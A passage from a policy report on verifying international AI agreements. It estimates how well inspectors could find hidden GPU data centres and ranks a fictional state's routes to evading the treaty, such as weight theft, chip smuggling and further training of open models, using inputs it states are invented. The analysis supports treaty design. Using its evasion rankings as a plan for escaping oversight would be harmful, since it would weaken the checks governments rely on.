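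Harack and colleagues add measures that act before a violation. *How to Catch a GPU* compares their proposal with seven others. Theirs is one of four that require an authority to approve training runs in advance, and one of three with offline licensing, in which chips work only while they hold a valid licence. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the only one of the eight that would gather chips into monitored facilities. Inspectors could have the power cut off if they could not tell what the chips were doing.

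### Searching for hidden data centres

A site can't be shut down until someone finds it. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates the size at which each kind of measure stops working, and concludes that the search for hidden sites will be the first to fail as dangerous training needs fewer chips. Two of the eight proposals, Al Ramiah's and Aguirre's, include no measures for finding hidden sites.

Satellites are best at spotting large data centres, whose cooling equipment can stand out. A data centre for 10,000 H100s may need cooling towers, which are unusual on a building of its size. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. These results don't account for deliberate attempts to hide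 a site.

Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall studied groups of 16 H100s, the size at which the draft treaty would start monitoring. With cooling, such a group draws about 26 kilowatts, roughly what 20 American households use, so it would stand out on a home's meter. It would also stand out on its own business meter, because its load stays steady day and night. Among nearly 800 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only 0.8% had a load that steady.

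Power companies already search for hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing electricity at up to about 4,000 sites, and Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kilowatts. The power company BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of its grid with the power its meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

A site that shares a meter with a much larger business is harder to find. Parshall assumes the business must use at least five times as much power as the hidden chips, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts in the United States for a group of 16 chips. Inspectors could visit some of these hosts at random, and the formula for the invented plutonium store would then apply, with N as the number of possible hosts and d as the number of hidden sites. The table shows how many visits would give a 95% chance of finding at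 least one site within two years.

| Size of training run | Hidden 16-chip sites | Visits per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |

The US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year, so a large country could manage even the number in the first row. Bigger runs are easier to find because they need more sites, and finding one site can expose the rest. Smaller runs are harder to find, which is a problem for a treaty that has to lower its threshold. If the compute needed for a dangerous model drops tenfold in a year, inspectors need to make about nine times as many visits.

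These figures are minimums. If the operator could also hide small groups of chips at much larger sites, inspectors would need 6,748 visits a year for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and 39,966 for one of 10²⁵. In the main figures, Parshall also assumes that inspectors find the chips on every visit to a host. If they missed the chips on half of those visits, they would need roughly twice as many visits.

The most important assumption is that the meter data are genuine. This is reasonable when a government is looking for a company that has broken the law, but much less so when the government itself is hiding the chips and can alter the records. Parshall limits the conclusion to domestic cases with trusted measurements and leaves out sites that generate their own power off the grid.

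### Four ways to estimate the chance of detection

Random visits have a calculable chance of success, but most searches for hidden sites rely on tips, images and trade records. Listner and colleagues outline four ways to estimate the chance that such a search succeeds. The examples below apply each one to a hidden data centre with 10,000 H100s, using invented inputs unless a source is named.

The simplest approach is an analogy with declared nuclear facilities, where inspectors using every available measure have about a 90% chance of detection. It assumes the same 90% for hidden sites if inspectors use every measure available there, and reduces the figure in proportion if some are missing. An inspectorate that could use three of five measures would therefore have a 54% chance of finding the data centre. Nobody can check this number, and the method would also give 54% for a container with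 100 chips, which is far harder to find.

**Bayesian analysis.** This approach calculates how far the evidence should change the analysts' starting probability that the state has a hidden site:

P(site | evidence) = P(evidence | site) × P(site) / P(evidence)

The vertical bar means "given". Inspectors raise an alarm if the result exceeds a set level, here 25%. Suppose a state with a hidden site has a 70% chance of showing an unexplained steady electrical load and a 50% chance of showing a gap in its chip records. A state without one has a 10% chance of showing each sign. In either kind of state, the two signs occur independently of each other.

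If analysts start with a 2% probability that a state has a hidden site, only both signs together raise it past the alarm level, to 42%. A state with a hidden site shows both signs 35% of the time, so the chance of detection is 35%. If analysts start at 10%, the electrical load alone raises the probability to 30%, enough to pass the alarm level. The chance of detection doubles to 70%, but false alarms rise from 1% to 10%.

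An AI counterpart to the IAEA's physical model could supply estimates of how often each sign appears. The starting probability is harder to justify. Listner and colleagues note that treating states equally would require the same figure for all of them, which is unrealistic.

**Frequency of past cases.** This approach divides the number of undetected violations by the total number of violations:

β = undetected / (undetected + detected)

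There are no past cases of hidden data centres under an AI agreement, so the nearest substitute is chip smuggling. The cases Epoch AI counted involve about 45% of the chips in its median estimate of the total smuggled, or 19% of its upper estimate. This calculation is partly circular, because Epoch AI assumed a detection rate to estimate the total. It also includes cases that came to light too late to stop a training run.

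Trials would give better data. A cooperating government could set up test sites without telling the analysts where they were, and the inspectorate could count how many the analysts found. The satellite test was a simple version of this, although four small sites are too few for a precise estimate.

**Errors at each stage.** The process approach divides intelligence work into planning, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. It estimates the chance that each stage misses the violation, and combines them:

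β = 1 − (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)(1 − β₃)(1 − β₄)(1 − β₅)

Suppose the chances of a miss are 10% in planning, 40% in collection, 10% in processing, 30% in analysis and 5% in dissemination. The chance of finding the data centre is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.95, or 32%. Halving the collection error would raise it to 43%, while halving the dissemination error would raise it only to 33%. Such comparisons help managers decide which stage to improve, even if the total is unreliable. The formula assumes that the errors are independent and that no later stage corrects an earlier one.

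With these inputs, the central estimates range from 32% to 70%, so analysts should use a range in the path calculation instead of one figure. If the hidden site were the only forbidden step on the state's best path, even 70% would fall short of the scoring method's 90% target.

### Published estimates for covert projects

The closest published estimates cover how much hardware a state could hide, not how likely inspectors are to find it. The most detailed comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that proposes a US–China agreement called Plan A. In a discussion under *Plan A*, a reader quotes the group's estimate that China could secretly obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% range) without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the agreement and that both governments act competently.

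The same discussion gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents before allowing for detection, enough for 150 clusters of 10,000. The group reports that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

Two summaries of the plan are more optimistic about the result. Astral Codex Ten reports that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, mostly by locating giant data centres and following sales records. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare, and that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

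Even if 98.5% of the chips expected to exist worldwide at the end of 2026 were traced, the rest would fill 64 clusters of 10,000 chips. Astral Codex Ten argues that a secret project of this relative size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive military advantage through AI that improves itself. That estimate depends on Plan A's other rules, which let lawful projects add compute but restrict new training methods that a secret project could copy. The estimate is also for superintelligence, and a secret project could break a lower limit sooner. If the agreement forbade any run of 10²⁶ FLOP, one of the 64 clusters could complete such a run in 289 days.

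### Steps that many paths share

One measure can cover many paths, so the IAEA considers the number of paths when it ranks its objectives. The and/or graph for AI contains 30 ways to train a model. Four of the five routes to a cluster end at a secret site, so 24 of the 30 paths include a secret site.

| Measure | Training paths covered, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | 30 |
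| Searches for hidden data centres | 24 |
| Chip registry combined with factory monitoring | 24 |
| Monitoring of work at declared clusters | 6 |
| Customs and payment checks for smuggled chips | 6 |

Better detection at a step that several paths share reduces the detection needed at their other steps. Suppose a state could divert, smuggle or secretly make chips, then use them at the same hidden site, and inspectors want a 90% chance of detecting each path. If they have a 50% chance of finding the site, they also need an 80% chance of detecting each way of getting the chips. If they raise the chance of finding the site to 70%, they need only a 67% chance of detecting each way of getting the chips. Better customs checks would help only with the smuggling path.

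However, counting the paths each measure covers can mislead. Stealing model weights is only one path in the graph, but it may be among the most attractive, and customs checks and factory inspections do nothing to stop it. Analysts therefore have to consider both how many paths a measure covers and how attractive those paths are.

How easily inspectors can detect a step also matters. Every path, including theft, ends with the state adapting or running a model on some hardware, so inspectors who could always detect that step would need little else. But it is one of the hardest steps to detect, because a stolen model may need only 16 chips to run. A chip registry is probably a better focus, because it covers most training paths and inspectors can check it against factory and sales records. It would still miss chips sold before tracking began unless their owners declared them.

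### When measures fail together

*Verification methods* compares combined measures to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. This works only if the measures have different weaknesses. If each of Baker and colleagues' six layers had an independent 50% chance of detecting a violation, together they would have a 98% chance. But some of the layers share weaknesses, although Baker and colleagues call them "largely independent". A government that intimidates staff can both silence whistleblowers and spoil interviews. A flaw in inspectors' data-analysis equipment could affect both network taps and power sensors.

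If the three technical layers always succeed or fail together, and the three that rely on people do too, inspectors have only two independent chances of detection, and the combined probability falls from 98% to 75%.

Another way to model the problem is to include a chance, c, that one cause disables every layer:

detection = (1 − c) × (1 − β₁β₂…β₆)

If c is 20%, the six layers give a 79% chance of detection, and adding more layers can never raise it above 80%. A seventh layer with a 50% chance of detection on its own would add less than one percentage point, whereas reducing c to 10% would raise the total to 89%.

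Inspectors can reduce c by choosing measures that depend on different people and records. Satellite images do not depend on the inspected government, and foreign chipmakers hold sales records that it cannot alter. The Institute for Progress recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute unilaterally, which would add another source outside the inspected state's control. *Verification methods* and Baker and colleagues both recommend exercises in which a team plays the violator. These can expose remaining weaknesses, and the results could show the inspectorate which measures failed together.

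## A worked ranking for an imaginary state

To score a state's paths, analysts need a grade for each step and an estimate of how likely inspectors are to detect that step. Nobody has collected these inputs for AI, so the example below uses invented ones. Safeguards planners also use fictional states. *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* works through several with different nuclear abilities, some with the Additional Protocol and some without.

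The state in this example has declared its data centres and promised not to build or possess a restricted AI system. A developer in another country has such a system. The best open-weight model falls slightly short of the restricted level, but further training could bring it to that level. The agreement allows the state to download that model but prohibits every other step below.

The state already has suitable training data and methods, and a weaker model of its own. This assumption removes the "and" gates for those inputs, so each path is a chain of one or two steps and the ordinary formulas apply.

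### Grades and targets

Every grade in the table is illustrative, and so is every detection probability.

| Step | Difficulty, time, cost | Weight | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse a declared cluster | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 90% |
| Download an open-weight model | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Train an existing model further | 2, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 10% |
| Steal the restricted system's weights | 3, 1, 1 | 1.67 | 30% |
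| Collect a stronger model's answers | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 30% |
| Divert declared chips | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Smuggle chips | 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 20% |
| Make chips in a secret factory | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 50% |
| Equip a hidden site and train there | 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 40% |

Misuse gets low grades because the chips, power and staff are already in place. The secret factory gets the highest grade on every measure because the scale has no grade for "nearly impossible". The 90% for misuse is optimistic because it relies on monitoring equipment that engineers have not finished.

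The path through the open-weight model shows how the formulas of Listner and colleagues work. Its length is 0 + 1.33 = 1.33. The state's best path is misuse, with a length of 0.67, so the payoff from the open-weight path is 0.67/1.33, or 0.5. With b, the cost of getting caught, at one-ninth, the target is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.11), or 82%. For this state the whole calculation reduces to:

target = 6 / (6 + l)

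The 6 is nine times the length of the best path.

| Path | Length | Payoff | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a declared cluster | 0.67 | 1.00 | 90% |
| Open-weight download and further training | 0 + 1.33 = 1.33 | 0.50 | 82% |
| Stolen weights | 1.67 | 0.40 | 78% |
| Distillation and further training | 1.00 + 1.33 = 2.33 | 0.29 | 72% |
| Diverted chips and a hidden site | 1.00 + 2.00 = 3.00 | 0.22 | 67% |
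| Smuggled chips and a hidden site | 2.00 + 2.00 = 4.00 | 0.17 | 60% |
| Secret chip factory and a hidden site | 3.00 + 2.00 = 5.00 | 0.13 | 55% |

These targets fall faster than those in the INMM article's nuclear case study, where a path of length 5 needs an 81% chance of detection. The nuclear state's best path had a length of 2.33, so its longer paths compared more favorably with it.

### Where this state would cheat

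The next table applies the product rule to each path. Its last column gives the state's expected payoff, where complying is worth 0.

| Path | Chance of detection | Target | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 1 − 0.1 = 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Open-weight download | 1 − (1.0 × 0.9) = 10% | 82% | 0.44 |
| Stolen weights | 1 − 0.7 = 30% | 78% | 0.25 |
| Distillation | 1 − (0.7 × 0.9) = 37% | 72% | 0.14 |
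| Diverted chips | 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 70% | 67% | −0.01 |
| Smuggled chips | 1 − (0.8 × 0.6) = 52% | 60% | 0.02 |
| Secret factory | 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 70% | 55% | −0.04 |

Only misuse, diversion and the secret factory meet their targets. Misuse has no margin, because at exactly 90% the state expects to do as well by cheating as by complying. Diversion exceeds its target by about three percentage points.

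A state that behaved as the model predicts would download the open-weight model and train it further, although misusing a data centre is technically easier. It would succeed nine times out of ten. This inspection plan would score below 10% on the method's measure of effectiveness. Catching nine out of ten attempts to misuse a data centre doesn't raise the score, because the state has a better option.

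Inspectors could close the open-weight path by raising their chance of detecting further training from 10% to 82%. That would also close the distillation path, which uses the same step, by raising the chance of detecting it to 87%. The state would then turn to theft, and to close that path inspectors would need a 78% chance of detection at a single step. Smuggling would then be the only path left with a positive payoff, and a 50% chance of finding the hidden site would be enough to close it.

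The last of these improvements is the smallest and probably the most realistic. Further training may need only 100 chips for a month, so an 82% chance of detecting it seems unachievable.

Making further training harder for the state would not solve the problem either. Even if both steps on the open-weight path had the worst possible grades, the path's length would be 6 and its target chance of detection would be 50%. A 10% chance of detection would be enough only if the path had a length of 54, which would take 18 steps with the worst grades.

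### When hidden sites are harder to find

The 40% chance of finding a hidden site affects three paths. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that detection gets much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is a good reason to try a lower figure. At 20%, the chance of detecting the diversion path drops to 1 − (0.5 × 0.8), or 60%, below its 67% target. The chance of detecting smuggling falls to 36%. The chance of detecting the secret factory also falls to 60%, but that still meets its 55% target.

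Diversion fails the test whenever the chance of finding the site is below about 33%. Analysts could hardly defend an estimate of 40% over one of 30%, so they should treat the result as undecided. The estimated chance of finding the site might also be too low. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that its 10,000-chip boundary rests on one open-research analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

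The chance of finding a site could fall over time even if inspectors' methods stayed the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development between a leading country and one six months behind. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project that starts later needs less time to catch up. In the paper's example, this time falls from 12 months to 5.7 over two years. If the imaginary state's 40% is the chance of finding a site within a year, and the chance is the same every month, then the chance of finding it within 5.7 months is about 22%, close to the lower figure in the test.

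The product rule also fails if one deception hides both the diversion of the chips and the site that received them. The inspectors' chance of detecting the path would then be no higher than their chance at the easier step, which is 50%. The same reasoning gives 40% for smuggling and 50% for the factory. All three paths would miss their targets, and only misuse would meet its target.

### When getting caught costs more

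A b of one-ninth describes a government that hardly minds getting caught. Gan assumes a more cautious one. In Gan's model, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, and an open race 1.0. A country that gets caught ends up in the race, so cheating gains it 0.7 if it succeeds and costs it 1.5 if it is caught. Dividing the loss by the gain gives a b of about 2.1.

The next table recalculates the targets with Gan's ratio and with a b of 1.

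| Path | Chance of detection | Target, b = 1/9 | Target, b = 1 | Target, b = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 90% | 90% | 50% | 32% |
| Open-weight download | 10% | 82% | 33% | 19% |
| Stolen weights | 30% | 78% | 29% | 16% |
| Distillation | 37% | 72% | 22% | 12% |
| Diverted chips | 70% | 67% | 18% | 9% |
| Smuggled chips | 52% | 60% | 14% | 7% |
| Secret factory | 70% | 55% | 12% | 6% |

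At either of the higher values of b, every path except the open-weight one meets its target, though theft does so only narrowly when b is 1. The open-weight path meets its target only if b is at least 4.5, meaning the state thinks it would lose at least 4.5 times as much from exposure as it would gain from success on its best path. For most paths in this example, heavier penalties could therefore be as effective as better inspections.

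Nobody knows the right value of b. Gan writes that no evidence guides two of the main values behind the payoffs, so 2.1 is no better founded than one-ninth. Parshall, who uses the same inequality to discuss hidden AI chips, calls the detection goal largely a political decision. A government that expects enormous benefits from a frontier model is more likely to cheat, so its inspectors need a higher detection goal.

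If b were 1/99, the targets would rise to 99% for misuse and 93% for the secret factory, and all seven paths would fail. Raising detection that far is practical for some measures. In Parshall's less favourable scenario, where small groups of chips can hide at much larger businesses, inspectors need 5,350 random visits a year for a 90% chance of finding part of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, and 9,780, less than twice as many, for a 99% chance. Inspectors have no similar set of places to visit for theft and further training.

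A low detection target can also deter a state yet provide too little protection if the state cheats anyway. At Gan's 32%, a state that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. If one success could cause a catastrophe, governments would want a higher chance of detection than deterrence alone requires.

### When the lowest grade is 1 instead of 0

The method's result changes if experts grade the steps from 1 to 4 instead of 0 to 3, even though their judgements stay the same. This happens because the method adds and divides grades that only rank the steps.

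Such grades can mislead. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives an example from an American military standard. A leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour gets a lower risk rating than a leak of ten pounds once a week, although the frequent small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

On the new scale, each step's weight rises by 1, so one-step paths grow by 1 and two-step paths by 2.

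| Path | Length, grades 0–3 | Target | Length, grades 1–4 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.67 | 90% | 1.67 | 90% |
| Open-weight download | 1.33 | 82% | 3.33 | 82% |
| Stolen weights | 1.67 | 78% | 2.67 | 85% |
| Distillation | 2.33 | 72% | 4.33 | 78% |
| Diverted chips | 3.00 | 67% | 5.00 | 75% |
| Smuggled chips | 4.00 | 60% | 6.00 | 71% |
| Secret factory | 5.00 | 55% | 7.00 | 68% |

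Theft now ranks ahead of the open-weight path, and diversion fails because its 70% chance of detection is below the new target of 75%. An inspectorate might spend millions closing that gap, even though only the numbers it assigned to the grades have changed.

Regrading the best path can have the same effect. If an expert using the original scale gave misuse a 1 for cost instead of a 0, its length would become 1.00 and the target for diversion would again be 75%.

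### When a free download is enough

Now suppose a developer releases an open-weight model that already has the restricted capability. The state can reach the end point by downloading it, with no further training. All three of the download's grades are 0, so the length of the best path, l₁, is 0.

The formula is undefined when the download's length is zero, because the payoff from the download is then 0/0. The table therefore gives the download a small length and reduces it step by step. It leaves out the old open-weight path because the state no longer needs further training.

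| Path | Original target | l₁ = 0.33 | l₁ = 0.1 | l₁ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 90% | 82% | 57% | 12% |
| Stolen weights | 78% | 64% | 35% | 5% |
| Distillation | 72% | 56% | 28% | 4% |
| Diverted chips | 67% | 50% | 23% | 3% |
| Smuggled chips | 60% | 43% | 18% | 2% |
| Secret factory | 55% | 38% | 15% | 2% |

As the download's length approaches zero, so do all the targets in the table. Taken literally, the formula means that inspectors no longer need to guard any of these paths. The download itself keeps a target of 90%, but inspectors have no chance of meeting that target, because downloading is lawful and may leave no sign they can see.

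This result makes some sense. If anyone can download the restricted system, inspecting data centres will not keep the state from getting it, and a government would be foolish to smuggle chips to build something it could download for free. An inspectorate in this position should stop claiming that its data-centre inspections prevent the state from acquiring the system.

However, the result depends on the assumption that every path leads to something equally valuable, because the formula measures a path's payoff only by how easy the path is. A state that misused a large cluster might build a system far beyond the restricted level, while the download would give it only what everyone else had. Abandoning the data-centre inspections would make that stronger system easier to build.

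The drop to zero is also partly a result of the scale. If the grades run from 1 to 4, so that the lowest is 1 instead of 0, the download has a length of 1, and the targets are 84% for misuse and 56% for the secret factory. The same expert judgements can therefore lead to a misuse target of either almost nothing or 84%.

A better response would be to change the end point. Negotiators could set the restricted level above what open models can do, and analysts could then redraw the paths and count only what the state would gain beyond the open models it can download for free.

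### Replacing the invented inputs

The failure of the open-weight path is the most stable result in the example. It holds under both grading scales and all three values of b in the table, whatever the chance of finding hidden sites. The result for diversion changes with almost any adjustment. An inspectorate could learn this before collecting any data, and would then know which estimates to improve first.

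The numbers in this example are invented, so they can't be used to determine whether a real state has the same weak points. *Performance Targets for Safeguards Effectiveness at the State Level* describes using targets both to plan inspections and to evaluate whether they achieved their goals, but the example illustrates only the planning. Evaluating a real inspectorate would require measuring, rather than calculating, how often it finds hidden training.

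Grades from real experts could replace the invented ones. *An expert elicitation of the proliferation resistance of using small modular reactors* collected structured judgements on how reactor designs, fuel cycles and institutions affect the risk of weapons proliferation. Its experts thought that better international safeguards and a few shared multinational fuel plants would help reduce that risk, whatever the type of reactor. A similar panel for AI could include people who have run large clusters, defended model weights or investigated smuggling. If they graded the steps separately before comparing answers, analysts could see where they disagreed.

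Expert grades would still be judgements. The National Research Council's *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2013) points out that assessing even measurable barriers to proliferation involves opinion, because experts choose the limits and thresholds. It also found that the studies it examined were weak at stating their uncertainty and at testing how much their results depended on the information collected.

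Krisper recommends replacing grades with ranges of real quantities, such as months or dollars, and simulating many combinations of them. Even without a simulation, ranges would show how uncertain this example's results are. If the chance of detecting chip diversion is between 30% and 70%, and the chance of finding a hidden site is between 20% and 50%, the chance of detecting the path is between 44% and 85%. The 67% target is inside that range, so the analysts cannot tell whether the path passes. If the chance of detecting further training is between 2% and 30%, the open-weight path clearly fails.

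The most important input is an ungraded assumption that further training can raise a downloaded open-weight model to the restricted level. If it can't, the open-weight path disappears and theft becomes the state's best option. Testers could investigate this by training the best open model with the resources a state might have and measuring how close it gets to that level.
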